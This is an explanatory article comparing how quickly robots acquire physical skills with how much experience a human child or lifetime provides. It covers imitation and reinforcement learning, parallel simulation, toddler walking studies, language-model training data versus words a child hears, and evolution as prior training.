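# Robot learning speed compared with a human lifetime of learning

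## What it means to learn faster than a human lifetime

Robot learning is the part of robotics in which a machine acquires a physical skill, such as walking or folding a shirt, from data or from its own attempts. Older robots followed movements that an engineer had programmed in advance. A person learns in one body, in real time, and sleeps for about a third of each day. Robots avoid some of these limits because engineers can copy what one machine has learned into another, run thousands of practice sessions in parallel, and keep them running overnight. Whether robots could therefore acquire skills faster than a person does over a lifetime depends a good deal on what "faster" means. It can refer to at least four quantities, and a robot can be ahead of people on one of them while being far behind on another.

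The comparison with a growing child predates the robots. In the paper that introduced the Turing test, Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers working steadily for fifty years might write by hand a program able to pass it, and said that a quicker method seemed desirable. He proposed to program a child's mind and then educate it. He attributed the adult mind to its initial state at birth, its education and its other experience. He hoped that the initial state would resemble a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that it would be easy to program. He assumed, "as a first approximation", that the work of education would be "much the same as for the human child". Turing noted that machine parts already ran about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, but he treated this as a margin of safety and did not claim that it would make the machine's education faster.

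Some roboticists have followed the proposal literally. In *Robots may care for you in old age*, Shaw (2019) described a robot whose development her group modelled on an infant's first ten months. The group locked some of the robot's joints and blurred its camera images to imitate a newborn's weak muscles and poor sight, then lifted each restriction once the robot had stopped improving under it. Shaw reports that the restrictions made the robot learn faster and more accurately. Most robot learning today starts instead with a large stock of recorded human skill.

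### How a robot learns to fold laundry

A policy is the learned program that turns what a robot senses into what it does. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy from the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry. The robot has two arms with simple grippers and three cameras. Its policy takes in the camera images, the joints' current positions and a written instruction, and returns target positions for the joints, fifty for each second of movement. Learning means adjusting the policy's internal numbers until the targets it returns make the robot fold the shirt.

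The first stage is pretraining, or training on a large, broad body of data before teaching a particular task. Amin and colleagues used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. They started from a model already trained on images and text. *World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey from 2026, describes starting from such a model as the usual way to make a vision-language-action model, a policy that combines a general grasp of images and words with movement. A robot foundation model is a large pretrained policy of this kind, meant to be adapted to many tasks and machines.

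The next stage is fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on one task, here with demonstrations of folding. Both stages so far rely mainly on imitation learning, in which the policy learns to copy recorded demonstrations. In its simplest form, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, this is ordinary supervised learning, in which the network is given the situation the expert faced and is trained to produce the expert's action. *LeRobot* (2026) notes that nobody has to define a reward and that the robot takes fewer risks through trial and error. The method's weakness is that each action changes what the robot faces next. A gripper that lands two centimetres off may leave the cloth in a shape that no demonstrator ever produced, and the policy then has nothing suitable to copy. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore warns that accurate copying does not guarantee success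 once the policy is running.

The remaining stage is practice. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards. Turing had already sketched the principle that events leading up to a reward become more likely to recur, and events leading up to a punishment less likely. In the laundry system, the robot attempts a fold and a person labels the attempt a success or a failure. The robot loses one point for every time step and many points for a failed attempt, so a quick success scores best. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If it predicts 100 steps and then, 50 steps later, predicts only 30 more, the robot is 20 steps ahead of expectation. Researchers call this gain the advantage of the actions it took. Amin and colleagues tag each action as positive or negative according to its advantage, train the policy on all the data with these tags,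 and then run it with the tag set to positive.

During some attempts, a person also steers the robot remotely to correct a mistake, and the system counts those corrections as positive. With this kind of practice, the robot more than doubled the number of varied garments it successfully folded per hour, and it folded unfamiliar items in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

Turing argued that a pupil taught only through rewards and punishments receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given, so learning by practice alone would be slow. A robot that receives one success label at the end of an attempt lasting several minutes has very little to learn from, which helps to explain why robots usually copy first and practise afterwards.

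### Four senses of "faster"

One way to learn faster is to need less experience per skill. Experience here means time or trials spent acting in a task or observing it, counted in hours, steps or attempts. Sample efficiency means how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level. The amount depends heavily on where the count starts. Counting only the laundry robot's folding demonstrations and practice leaves out its tens of thousands of hours of pretraining, just as counting only the afternoon in which an eight-year-old learns to fold a shirt leaves out eight years of handling objects. What a learner brings from before the count starts is its prior, and many disputes over whether machines or children learn from less are really about the prior.

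Wall-clock time per skill is the time that passes while a learner trains, regardless of how much experience it gathers. A single physical robot gathers experience only in real time. Brendan Tidd, a roboticist at the Australian science agency CSIRO, told Radcliffe and Green (2026), "One minute of data takes one minute of real time." With simulation and parallel practice, a learner can gather more than a minute of experience in each minute of real time.

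Learning speed can also mean the total experience gathered per day across all the machines that contribute to one policy. Elon Musk's plans for Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus rely on this volume to compensate for low sample efficiency. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts Tesla's Optimus Robot Will Wash, Dry and Put Away*, he likened the robot's training to raising a toddler and said that Tesla would need some 10,000 to 20,000 robots practising through play to generate enough data.

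Finally, a learner may keep more of its skills and apply them to new tasks. Shaw gives the example of a robot that has learned to make tea and uses the same skills to make coffee. Reusing skills reduces the experience needed to learn each later skill, and the savings add up over a lifetime. Ten skills that each take 10,000 hours to learn from scratch take 100,000 hours in total. If each skill after the first takes half as long because of what the learner already knows, the total is 55,000 hours.

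Machines often struggle to retain old skills while learning new ones. Zhang and Deng (2026) point out in *Neuro Inspired Robotics* that naive fine-tuning risks erasing a policy's earlier abilities. Amin and colleagues address a related problem, gradual drift, by keeping the accumulated data and restarting from the original pretrained network at every round of practice.

These quantities differ from the speed at which a robot performs a skill it already has. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* describes a towel-folding robot from the French start-up Gobano Robotics that, according to the company, worked an 18-hour shift with a 99.5 percent success rate, at 68 percent of a human worker's throughput. Over that shift it did about as much work as a person would in twelve hours. The figures don't show how long the robot took to learn the task.

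### From experience to elapsed time

A simple relation connects sample efficiency with the clock:

wall-clock time = experience needed ÷ (number of parallel learners × speed relative to real time × share of time spent practising)

Suppose a skill needs 10,000 hours of experience, however many robots share the practice. One physical robot practising 20 hours a day would take 500 days to learn it. The largest fleet in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) has 96 robots, which pool their attempts to update one shared policy. If pooling loses nothing, 96 robots on the same schedule would take about 5 days, and 4,096 simulated robots running at real-time speed without a break would take about 2.4 hours.

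In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot to cross rough ground and climb stairs in under twenty minutes, using 4,096 simulated robots on a single workstation graphics processor. Each simulated robot took 24 steps between policy updates, and 50 steps made up one second of simulated time. Over 1,500 updates, the robots took about 147 million steps in total, or 819 hours of simulated experience, but each robot contributed only 12 minutes. Since the run took nearly 20 minutes, including the time spent updating the policy, each robot ran somewhat slower than real time, and the whole gain came from running many at once.

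The relation is a simplification that mostly errs towards optimism. It covers the gathering of experience but ignores the computation that turns experience into a better policy. It also treats hours as interchangeable, although a robot's later attempts are worth more because earlier ones have changed its policy. Ten thousand robots could gather 10,000 hours of experience in one hour, but each could finish only six attempts at a ten-minute task, leaving little time for later attempts to benefit from earlier ones. Rudin and colleagues found a version of this limit. Training time fell almost in proportion as they added robots up to about 4,000, after which the gains slowed. When they split a fixed amount of experience among too many robots, the policy became sharply worse because each robot walked too briefly between updates to provide useful experience.

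Robots can also spend less of their time practising than expected. In the 96-robot fleet, faults took up only 1.3 percent of robot time, but people still had to reset the scene and label the outcome of each attempt.

### A lifetime and a childhood in hours

Comparing these figures with a person's learning requires a human total in the same unit. Eighty years at 16 waking hours a day is 467,200 hours, rounded here to 467,000 for a waking lifetime. An 18-year childhood at the same rate is about 105,000 hours. That is somewhat too high, because infants sleep more than eight hours a day, but the error is too small to affect comparisons of this kind. If a child were awake for only 12 hours a day during the first three years, the total would fall by about 4 percent.

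These are upper limits on experience of all kinds, and any single skill takes far less. A skill that takes 10,000 hours uses about 2 percent of a waking lifetime. The table applies the relation to both measures, again assuming that pooling loses nothing and that each physical robot practises 20 hours a day. The person in the first row practises during every waking hour, which no one does.

| Learners | Hours gathered per day | 10,000-hour skill | Childhood (105,000 hours) | Waking lifetime (467,000 hours) |
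|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 16 | 625 days | 18 years | 80 years |
| One robot | 20 | 500 days | 14 years | 64 years |
| 96 robots | 1,920 | 5 days | 55 days | 8 months |
| 4,096 simulated robots at real-time speed | 98,304 | 2.4 hours | 26 hours | 5 days |
| 10,000 robots | 200,000 | 1.2 hours | 13 hours | 2.3 days |

A single robot gathers experience only slightly faster than a person. Its only advantage is four more hours a day, so it would need 64 years to match a person's waking lifetime. The dramatic figures in the table come from using many robots, and the whole table counts only hours gathered. A fleet that accumulates 467,000 hours in eight months has not necessarily learned what a person learns in eighty years, because that depends on how much skill it extracts from each hour and how much it keeps.

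A more sample-efficient policy can easily take longer to train. A policy that needs 1,000 hours of practice on one robot takes 50 days to train, while one that needs ten times as much experience, spread over 96 robots, takes about five. The first learns more from each hour of practice, but a factory owner would probably prefer the second. Similarly, the walking robot of Rudin and colleagues finished training within twenty minutes but used 819 hours of practice, as much as a person's waking hours over seven weeks.

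Zhang and Deng compare robots with a seven-year-old who can open unfamiliar drawers, catch a flying toy and play the piano, having learned all of it in one body. Seven years contain at most about 41,000 waking hours. Robot policies trained on over a million recorded attempts, pooled from dozens of robots, still fail at tasks this simple. Zhang and Deng conclude that scale alone cannot explain the difference, which they attribute to the design of the nervous system. They are surely right that the robots' larger number of recorded attempts has not closed the gap. But their count for the child begins at birth, and they themselves describe the nervous system as the product of an evolutionary experiment lasting hundreds of millions of years. A child's brain may therefore start out much less blank than the notebook Turing compared it to.

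## What a child learns from, and how much of it

Any single skill takes up only a small part of a child's waking hours. Psychologists have counted the steps and falls of children learning to walk, and have estimated how many words children hear. A toddler and a simulated robot learn to walk with roughly similar amounts of practice, but a large language model is trained on thousands of times more words than a child hears.

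### Steps and falls

For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Adolph, Cole and colleagues filmed infants at free play, whereas earlier studies had asked infants to walk in a straight line across a mat. Jarrett's *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?* (2012) gives the sample as 151 infants aged 11 to 19 months, each with a caregiver present. Most played in a laboratory playroom, but the Daily Mail's *Mini marathons* reports that the researchers filmed 15 at home. In an hour, the average toddler took 2,368 steps, travelled 701 metres and fell 17 times, while moving for only 32.3 percent of the time. HuffPost UK reported that one fell 69 times in an hour.

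The usual daily figures of about 14,200 steps and 102 falls are hourly counts multiplied by six, assuming that a toddler is active for half of a 12-hour waking day. Two later studies suggest that this assumption is reasonable. Franchak, Ford and colleagues (2026), in *Infants' Daily Routines Shape Opportunities for Perceptual-Motor Exploration*, texted caregivers at random moments and found that play took up half of infants' waking time. Franchak, Rousey and Wang (2026), in *Natural Statistics of Infants' Everyday Motor Experiences Relate to Sitting and Walking*, put motion sensors in infants' leggings for whole days at home. Walkers aged 11 to 14 months were upright for 35 percent of their waking time, or about 4.2 hours of a 12-hour day. The daily figures require just under two hours of actual movement, which fits well within that time even though "upright" here includes kneeling and standing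 with support.

It is harder to say how long the learning lasts. Infants take their first unsupported steps between about 8 and 18 months of age, and their balance keeps improving for up to six months afterwards, according to *The Impact of Different Periods of Walking Experience on Kinematic Gait Parameters*. At Adolph's rate, a toddler would take about 2.6 million steps and fall nearly 19,000 times in six months. That would include about 1,100 hours of play, with the toddler moving for about 350 of them.

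Other daily counts give different totals of the same order of magnitude. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* estimates that toddlers take about 9,000 steps a day, or 1.6 million over six months. Adolph told Popular Science that infants took about 4,000 steps an hour when the caregiver was not playing with them. At six hours a day, that would be 4.4 million steps in six months.

The four-legged robot that Rudin and colleagues trained in simulation used 819 hours of experience, which falls between the toddler's 350 hours of movement and 1,100 hours of play. The comparison is rough because four legs are steadier than two and the toddler's count leaves out months of kicking, crawling and pulling up on furniture. Kicking alone might add a good deal, since alternating kicks are a precursor of walking and, as *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* points out, nobody knows how much leg practice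 an infant needs before the first step. Even so, these figures don't suggest that the robot needs thousands of times more practice than a child. The large difference is in wall-clock time, since the robot took under twenty minutes and the toddler took half a year.

### Short walks on crooked paths

Adolph and colleagues found that infants walked in short bursts along changing paths, often too briefly or irregularly for the steps to count as a steady gait. Sensor recordings by Franchak, Rousey and Wang show a similar pattern across the whole day. Of some 62,000 stretches that infants spent in one position, 86 percent lasted less than a minute. But those short stretches made up only 28 percent of waking time, so a typical day mixes frequent changes of position with long spells in a high chair or a parent's arms.

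Research on motor learning suggests that such practice might help because people who practise under changing conditions have to learn how to adjust, while repeating one movement under the same conditions tends to teach a fixed solution to one problem. Walkers constantly have to adjust to slopes, clutter and other people. Psychologists can't easily test this on infants, who walk so much every day that the effect of any extra practice in an experiment would be hard to detect.

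Ossmy, Hoch and colleagues (2018), in *Variety Wins*, used simulated soccer-playing robots instead. They recorded where infants put their feet during 20 minutes of free play, took four-minute samples from 15 of them and joined these into an hour-long training course. A simulated humanoid walked the course repeatedly while an optimiser adjusted 25 settings of its gait, such as step length and torso sway. The optimiser rewarded distance covered towards each target and penalised falls. Other teams trained on straight lines, circles or squares, and one kept its original settings. Kicking and all other skills were the same for every team.

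Each pair of teams played 1,000 matches. The infant-trained team won 2,888 of its 4,000 games and lost 75, while the team trained on straight lines won 611 and lost 2,295. This result is weaker than it looks, because soccer is full of turns and stops, and a team that has only walked straight ahead is bound to do badly. A second tournament is more convincing because every team in it had practised turning and stopping. The researchers sorted the other 75 infants into five groups by how their paths varied, and trained a team on each group. The team whose training paths varied most across all the measures won 3,420 of 5,000 games and lost 54.

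Varied paths trained a simulated robot well in the experiment, so it is plausible, but not established, that they also help infants. Some of a child's apparent sample efficiency may therefore come from how varied the practice is. A robot given equally varied practice could share that advantage without a better learning algorithm.

### Words heard and read

Machines learn language far less efficiently than children do. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, sets rough bounds on how much speech a child hears. The upper bound is about a million words a month, or 60 million words by age five and more than 200 million by age 20. Reading two or three books a week adds some 10 million words a year, bringing a literate 20-year-old to perhaps 400 million. Children who grow up with much less speech around them hear about 100,000 words a month, or 6 million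 by age five and about 30 million by age 20.

HuffPost UK quotes Adolph as saying, for comparison, that middle-class infants hear 2,150 words an hour. At 12 hours a day, that is about 770,000 words a month, a little under Frank's upper bound.

Developers measure a language model's training text in tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Frank gives 500 billion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 and a trillion for DeepMind's Chinchilla. A trillion is about 170,000 times the number of words a five-year-old in a quiet home has heard, which is the gap of five orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-3's total is about 1,250 times that of the literate 20-year-old, or three orders. Counting tokens as if they were words overstates both gaps slightly.

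The gap has grown since Frank wrote. A LessWrong post lists openly documented training sets of 15 to 40 trillion tokens, the largest used for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The last column of the table shows how long a person who hears a million words a month would take to hear as many words.

| Learner | Words or tokens | Time at a million words a month |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, lower estimate | 6 million | 6 months |
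| Five-year-old, upper estimate | 60 million | 5 years |
| Literate 20-year-old, upper estimate | 400 million | 33 years |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion | 42,000 years |
| Chinchilla | 1 trillion | 83,000 years |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 3.3 million years |

In *Brains over Bots* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics wrote that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. The institute did not show how it calculated this figure, but a million words a month for 92,000 years comes to 1.1 trillion words, so it probably divided a training set of roughly that size by a child's yearly intake. Half as many words at half the monthly rate would give the same answer. As the table shows, the result depends heavily on which model and which child are compared. Roboticists have estimated a similar gap of 100,000 years for their own training data.

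The model still learns to write in less time than a child takes to learn to talk, because many chips process the text in parallel and finish within months.

Several things might explain the child's advantage. *Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026) treats language as something children build up from what they hear. In announcing this framework, the institute said that children learn quickly because they seek out experience, for example by crawling towards a toy, pointing at it, putting it in their mouths and hearing someone name it. Frank lists the richness of a child's senses, the social give-and-take of conversation and what evolution may have built in. He also suspects that part of the gap comes from the tests, since psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of help, while language models face difficult reasoning problems. He doubts that fairer tests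 would close the gap, because adults pass most of the models' tests after reading and hearing far less than the models have.

### What the eyes take in

Counting bytes instead of words can reverse the comparison. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated how much visual data a four-year-old has received, using a calculation described in the LessWrong post. The two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres. If each carries 10 bytes a second for 16,000 waking hours, the total is about 1,150 terabytes. A language model's training text of 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, takes up 20 terabytes. By this estimate, the child has received more than fifty times as much data as the model.

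The post then corrects several of the inputs. Measurements on guinea-pig retinas suggest about 10 bits a second per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. Because the two eyes see nearly the same scene, the post counts the second eye as adding only 20 percent more information. With these changes, a four-year-old has taken in about 86 terabytes, roughly the same as the 80 terabytes in a 40-trillion-token training set. The post estimates that a 12-year-old is ahead by a factor of 4 in stored bytes, or 15 after allowing for how far text can be compressed.

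The child's large data advantage in LeCun's comparison thus mostly disappears, but so does the child's enormous deficit when researchers count words. If sight helps a child learn what words mean, the child is not learning from a tiny data set.

Byrnes gives a good reason to doubt that the volume of visual data matters this much. By his rough recollection, more than 99 percent of the data reaching the brain is visual, yet people born blind or deafblind are about as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except at tasks that directly need the missing sense. He adds that a fair comparison would include the images current models train on, since they no longer learn from text alone.

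The objection is especially strong for robots. A person born blind can learn to fold a shirt by touch, which adds very little to a count of bytes, and a robot's cameras can fill a disk with footage of a motionless arm. Hours of practice and numbers of attempts are cruder measures, but they are harder to inflate in this way.

### Models trained on a child's share

Another way to find out how much a child's experience contains is to train a machine on it. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1 percent of the child's waking hours over the period. The network learned to match video frames with words spoken at the time, and to separate frames from words spoken at other moments. When given a word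 and four pictures, it chose the right picture 61.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 66.7 percent on the same test.

A small part of one child's experience is enough for a network with no built-in knowledge of language to link some common nouns with what they refer to. The test covered only 22 concepts, though, and the network learned nothing about how to act. It also learned from experience in which the child had already decided where to look and what to pick up.

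Head cameras don't record touch or the sense of where the limbs are, and a robot would need both. *Simulating Infant First-Person Sensorimotor Experience via Motion Retargeting from Babies to Humanoids* (López, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs some of this information from ordinary video. The software estimates the infant's posture in each frame, makes a simulated infant body or a child-sized robot repeat the movements, and records what its skin sensors, joints and eyes would register. The method offers a way to collect such data in future, but it cannot yet replace a childhood's worth, since the recording used for the accuracy tests lasts under two minutes.

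For text, the main test is the BabyLM challenge, in which entrants train language models on 10 million or 100 million words, amounts that a child might hear. Frank had written that models trained on human-like amounts of language could at best produce incoherent text and could not pick up new tasks from a prompt. The results were better than that suggests, at least for knowledge of language. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' report on the first round, found that the winning entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. Ordering the text from simple to difficult, as parents are sometimes thought to do, brought little improvement. The following year's round added a track for models trained on images as well as text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reported that no entry in that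 track beat the organisers' own baselines. Sight may still be what makes children efficient learners, but engineers had not yet found out how to use it in models.

The word limits also understate a little how much the machines trained, because entrants in the first round could run through the same text as often as they liked. Byrnes objects to ignoring such repetition when comparing machines with people. A person who replays a memory briefly stops paying attention to the outside world, so replay takes time away from new experience, whereas a computer can go through a text hundreds of times before the next sentence arrives.

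### Evolution as earlier training

Every figure so far starts at birth or later, but evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain. Frank describes two ways this could speed up learning. Infants may be born with core knowledge of objects, agents and events, or their brains may be structured to acquire it quickly. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, points out that many animals can do complicated things soon after birth, before they have had much time to learn. He argues that training an artificial network from a random start therefore corresponds to evolution and an animal's lifetime of learning combined.

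Evolution can pass on far less information than it would take to specify the brain's wiring. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which holds two bits because it is one of four possibilities. That makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and only a fraction of it concerns the brain. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, according to the LessWrong post. Storing one bit for each would take 25,000 times the genome's capacity. Zador's estimate is higher because a wiring plan also has to specify which cells each connection joins. At about 37 bits for each of 100 trillion connections, the plan would take several hundred thousand times the genome's capacity.

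A genome therefore can't contain an adult's skills, such as driving or playing the piano, as a finished network. Zador accepts this limit, which he calls a genomic bottleneck, but argues that it makes evolution find compact rules for wiring a brain, and that such rules are likely to work in many situations. Short rules can produce the inborn drives that the LessWrong post suggests, such as curiosity, hunger and pain, which direct a child's attention to experiences worth learning from. The post also suggests that brain size helps, since larger artificial networks generally reach the same accuracy from less data. Growing more of the same tissue needs few extra instructions. Byrnes thinks a brain differs from an enormous language model in many ways, including how it is wired and how it goes on learning.

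Much of what looks inborn in an adult may be learned in childhood. The post describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues in which adults finished a simple computer game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects so that players couldn't recognise them, the game took over 20 minutes. The players could no longer use what they knew about objects such as ladders and spikes. Evolution may help people see a ladder as an object, but everyone learns about ladders after birth.

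The comparison with robots depends heavily on where the count of a person's learning starts. If all of evolution counts as training, a person has hundreds of millions of years of earlier trials behind every skill, and a simulated robot that learns to walk from a random start looks extremely efficient. Some forecasters of AI progress use evolution as a yardstick in this way. But it is a strange basis for judging a learner, because nearly all of those trials left no usable record, and the child inherited at most 750 megabytes of instructions for building a brain.

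If a person starts with only what they inherit at birth, they still have to learn most of their particular skills through a lifetime of experience, so that lifetime is still a fair measure of how much learning those skills take. Much of what a robot starts with can be skills copied from another machine that learned them, whereas each child has to learn about drawers from scratch.

Byrnes avoids the dispute over evolution by imagining a machine that also has years of general experience before it learns to drive. He accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with the vast training data of a self-driving car, since the teenager has nearly two decades of other experience. So he imagines a general learning algorithm that gets 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then the same 30 hours at the wheel. He says that no existing algorithm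 could then drive as well as a person, and that if one could, someone would already have built such a system, because it would be far easier than what the car companies do. The post is more optimistic and gives about a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of a current method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. That would be roughly 17,500 hours if the car drove around the clock, or nearly 600 times the teenager's 30.

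## Learning by practice on one real robot

Byrnes's learner driver is imaginary, but real robot arms have learned narrower skills, such as fitting a memory card into a computer, from an hour or two of practice. The robot tries the task, a computer records and scores the attempt and uses it to improve the policy, and a person or a scripted movement resets everything for the next try.

### One round of the loop

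Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used a system they call HIL-SERL to train a robot arm to insert memory cards. The arm starts with the card in its gripper, somewhere above the slot. At each step, the policy takes small camera images and readings from the arm and outputs a short movement. A controller limits how hard the arm can push, so that random movements early in practice don't break anything.

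The computer stores what the robot sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. A separate network classifies the camera images by whether the card is fully in, and the robot gets a reward of one if it is and zero otherwise. An attempt counts as a success just before the card locks into place, so the card is easy to pull out again. Training this network typically took 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which the researchers could collect in about five minutes. While the arm keeps practising, another process uses the stored steps to improve the policy and periodically sends the arm a new version.

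Improving the policy means working out which movements helped. The system estimates a value for each action in each situation, using a rule of this form:

value of an action = reward received now + γ × value of the next action

Here γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.97, the movement that seats the card is worth 1, a movement ten steps earlier is worth 0.74, and one a hundred steps earlier is worth 0.05. Value spreads backwards from the moments of success, and the policy shifts towards the actions with the highest values. Since a late reward is worth less than an early one, the robot also learns to work faster.

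### What slows practice down

The robot can't learn which movements lead to success until it has succeeded at least once, and an arm that moves at random may never seat a memory card. When Luo and colleagues let their system practise without human demonstrations or corrections, it scored 0 percent on all three tasks they tried. Longer tasks are harder still, because the robot has to get more steps right in a row by chance.

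Practice also runs in real time. If an attempt and its reset take ten seconds, a robot can make 540 attempts in an hour and a half. Many household tasks also need a person to do the reset, such as rumpling a shirt again so the robot can fold it. Amin and colleagues say their laundry system isn't fully autonomous because it needs people for resets, labelling and corrections.

Practice can also damage robots. Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Which AI for robotics?* that gathering enough attempts on real machines is sometimes impossible because too many robots would break in failed attempts, and that flying robots could also endanger people. Even gentle practice wears out parts. In an early experiment at Google, the fingers of identical grippers wore down unevenly over a few months and ended up with visibly different shapes.

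### From 800,000 grasps to twenty minutes of walking

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that is a useful starting point for measuring progress. Between 6 and 14 robot arms tried to pick objects out of bins for two months, making about 800,000 attempts in total. One arm working at the same pace would have needed about 1 to 2.3 years.

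The task suited unattended practice. The bins had sloping sides, so objects didn't get stuck in the corners, and an arm could reset the scene by dropping whatever it had picked up. The system scored each attempt by checking whether the gripper had closed completely. This test missed thin objects, so the system also compared photographs of the bin before and after the drop. People only had to switch the system on and change the objects.

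A network learned to use a camera image and a proposed movement to predict the chance of a successful grasp. Before each movement, the controller scored 64 proposals and generated new ones similar to the best six, for three rounds in all. It repeated this process two to five times a second, so the arm could correct itself as it approached an object.

The arms learned slowly. With random movements, they picked something up in 10 to 30 percent of attempts. Levine and colleagues trained networks on different shares of the data and tested them on clearing a bin of unfamiliar objects. The network trained on the first eighth of the data, roughly 100,000 attempts, failed on 47.5 percent of its first 30 grasps. With half the data, the failure rate was 25 percent, and with all of it, 17.5 percent. A hand-designed system failed on 50.8 percent. The learned system had no demonstrations to copy, about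 half of its practice attempts were random, and the researchers updated the network only four times during the two months. Much of the practice therefore went into movements that a better policy would not have tried.

By 2022, researchers could teach a four-legged robot to walk with far less practice and without a simulator. A system called DayDreamer did it in about an hour, and another project that year, *A Walk in the Park*, did it in about 20 minutes.

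DayDreamer reduced the practice needed on the real robot by using a world model, a network that learns to predict what the robot will sense and what reward it will receive after a given action. The policy then practises on sequences of these predictions. A computer can generate many sequences while the robot takes a few steps, so each minute of real experience supports far more than a minute of practice. The policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes, for example by adopting a gait that works only in the predictions, so the robot keeps walking in the real world and the new data corrects the model.

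*A Walk in the Park* used no world model and got more out of stored experience. Older methods often used a batch of steps to improve the policy once, then discarded the batch because it came from an outdated policy. The value rule above can use actions chosen by any policy, so a stumble in the second minute can still improve the policy in the fifteenth. Repeated training on a small amount of data tends to make the value estimates overconfident, so the method also needs techniques to limit this.

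The robot's twenty minutes of practice is about a thousandth of the 350 hours for which a toddler moves during six months of learning to walk, but the robot had less to learn. It started with four legs and a finished body and needed a usable gait, whereas a toddler has to balance on two legs through clutter and up slopes while still growing. The simulated robots of Rudin and colleagues used far more experience, but they also learned to climb stairs. Much of the physical robot's apparent advantage may therefore come from learning an easier kind of walking.

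### A person at the robot's elbow

Handling objects is harder to learn from scratch, so HIL-SERL gives the robot a better starting point. The part of its network that processes images is already trained on a large collection of photographs. People then provide 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task. During practice, a person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse whenever the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from. The system stores these corrections with the demonstrations and draws half of every training batch from this store. This way, a few minutes of skilled human control still influence training after the robot has made thousands of clumsy movements.

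The table gives some of the results. The imitation policies for the first four tasks learned from the same number of attempts and a comparable number of corrections, but copied the person's actions without using rewards. Corrections weren't practical for whipping and flipping, so the imitation policies for those tasks copied 50 and 200 demonstrations.

| Task | Practice (hours) | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
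|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% |

The hours cover everything the robot did during training, including scripted movements and planned stops. They leave out the demonstrations, but 30 demonstrations of ten seconds each would add only five minutes.

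Corrections mattered a great deal for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the system inserted the memory card in 48 percent of trials and never completed the dashboard task, though it still flipped the object every time. Luo and colleagues say practising for reward works better than imitation because the robot tries many positions slightly off the demonstrated path and learns which movements lead back. In the memory-card task, the positions the robot visited gradually formed a funnel leading to the slot. The trained policies also coped with disturbances. When someone forced a gripper open in the middle of the dashboard task, the robot picked up the part and carried on.

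A perfect score over 100 trials is impressive but doesn't rule out occasional failures. A policy that fails 3 percent of the time would still complete 100 trials without a mistake about one time in twenty. The claim of "superhuman" speed needs more caution. HIL-SERL finished its tasks 1.8 times as fast as the imitation policies on average, but those policies had copied people steering an arm with a 3D mouse, and someone using their own hands would be much harder to beat.

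More recent methods are designed to get more from each correction. *ReF-HIL* (2026) changes how the system assigns value to actions close to those a person chose. It still starts with 20 demonstrations per task and relies on a person with a 3D mouse. Its five test tasks include precision assembly and handling soft objects. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes two other successors that apply the approach to vision-language-action models. ConRFT combines copying with learned values, and HAPO uses people's corrections to steer the model away from poor movements.

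### Practice on top of a pretrained policy

RECAP, the method behind the laundry robot of Amin and colleagues, starts with an already capable policy, so practice only has to make it faster and more reliable. It also updates the policy less often than HIL-SERL, which learns while the arm is moving. The robots complete a batch of attempts, and the researchers then retrain the policy before the next round. *ExToken* (2026) points out that tagging actions by their advantage lets the policy learn from poor attempts as well as good ones.

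Amin and colleagues report how many attempts the robots made, and the hours of practice in the table are estimated from that number. The estimate counts every attempt as lasting the full time limit for success and excludes the time spent on resets.

| Task | Attempts in two rounds | Estimated practice (robot-hours) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 | 33 | Over 90% success, 50% more items per hour |
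| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up | 1,200 | 67 | 97% success |
| Assembling and labelling boxes | 1,920 | 320 | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, twice as many boxes per hour |

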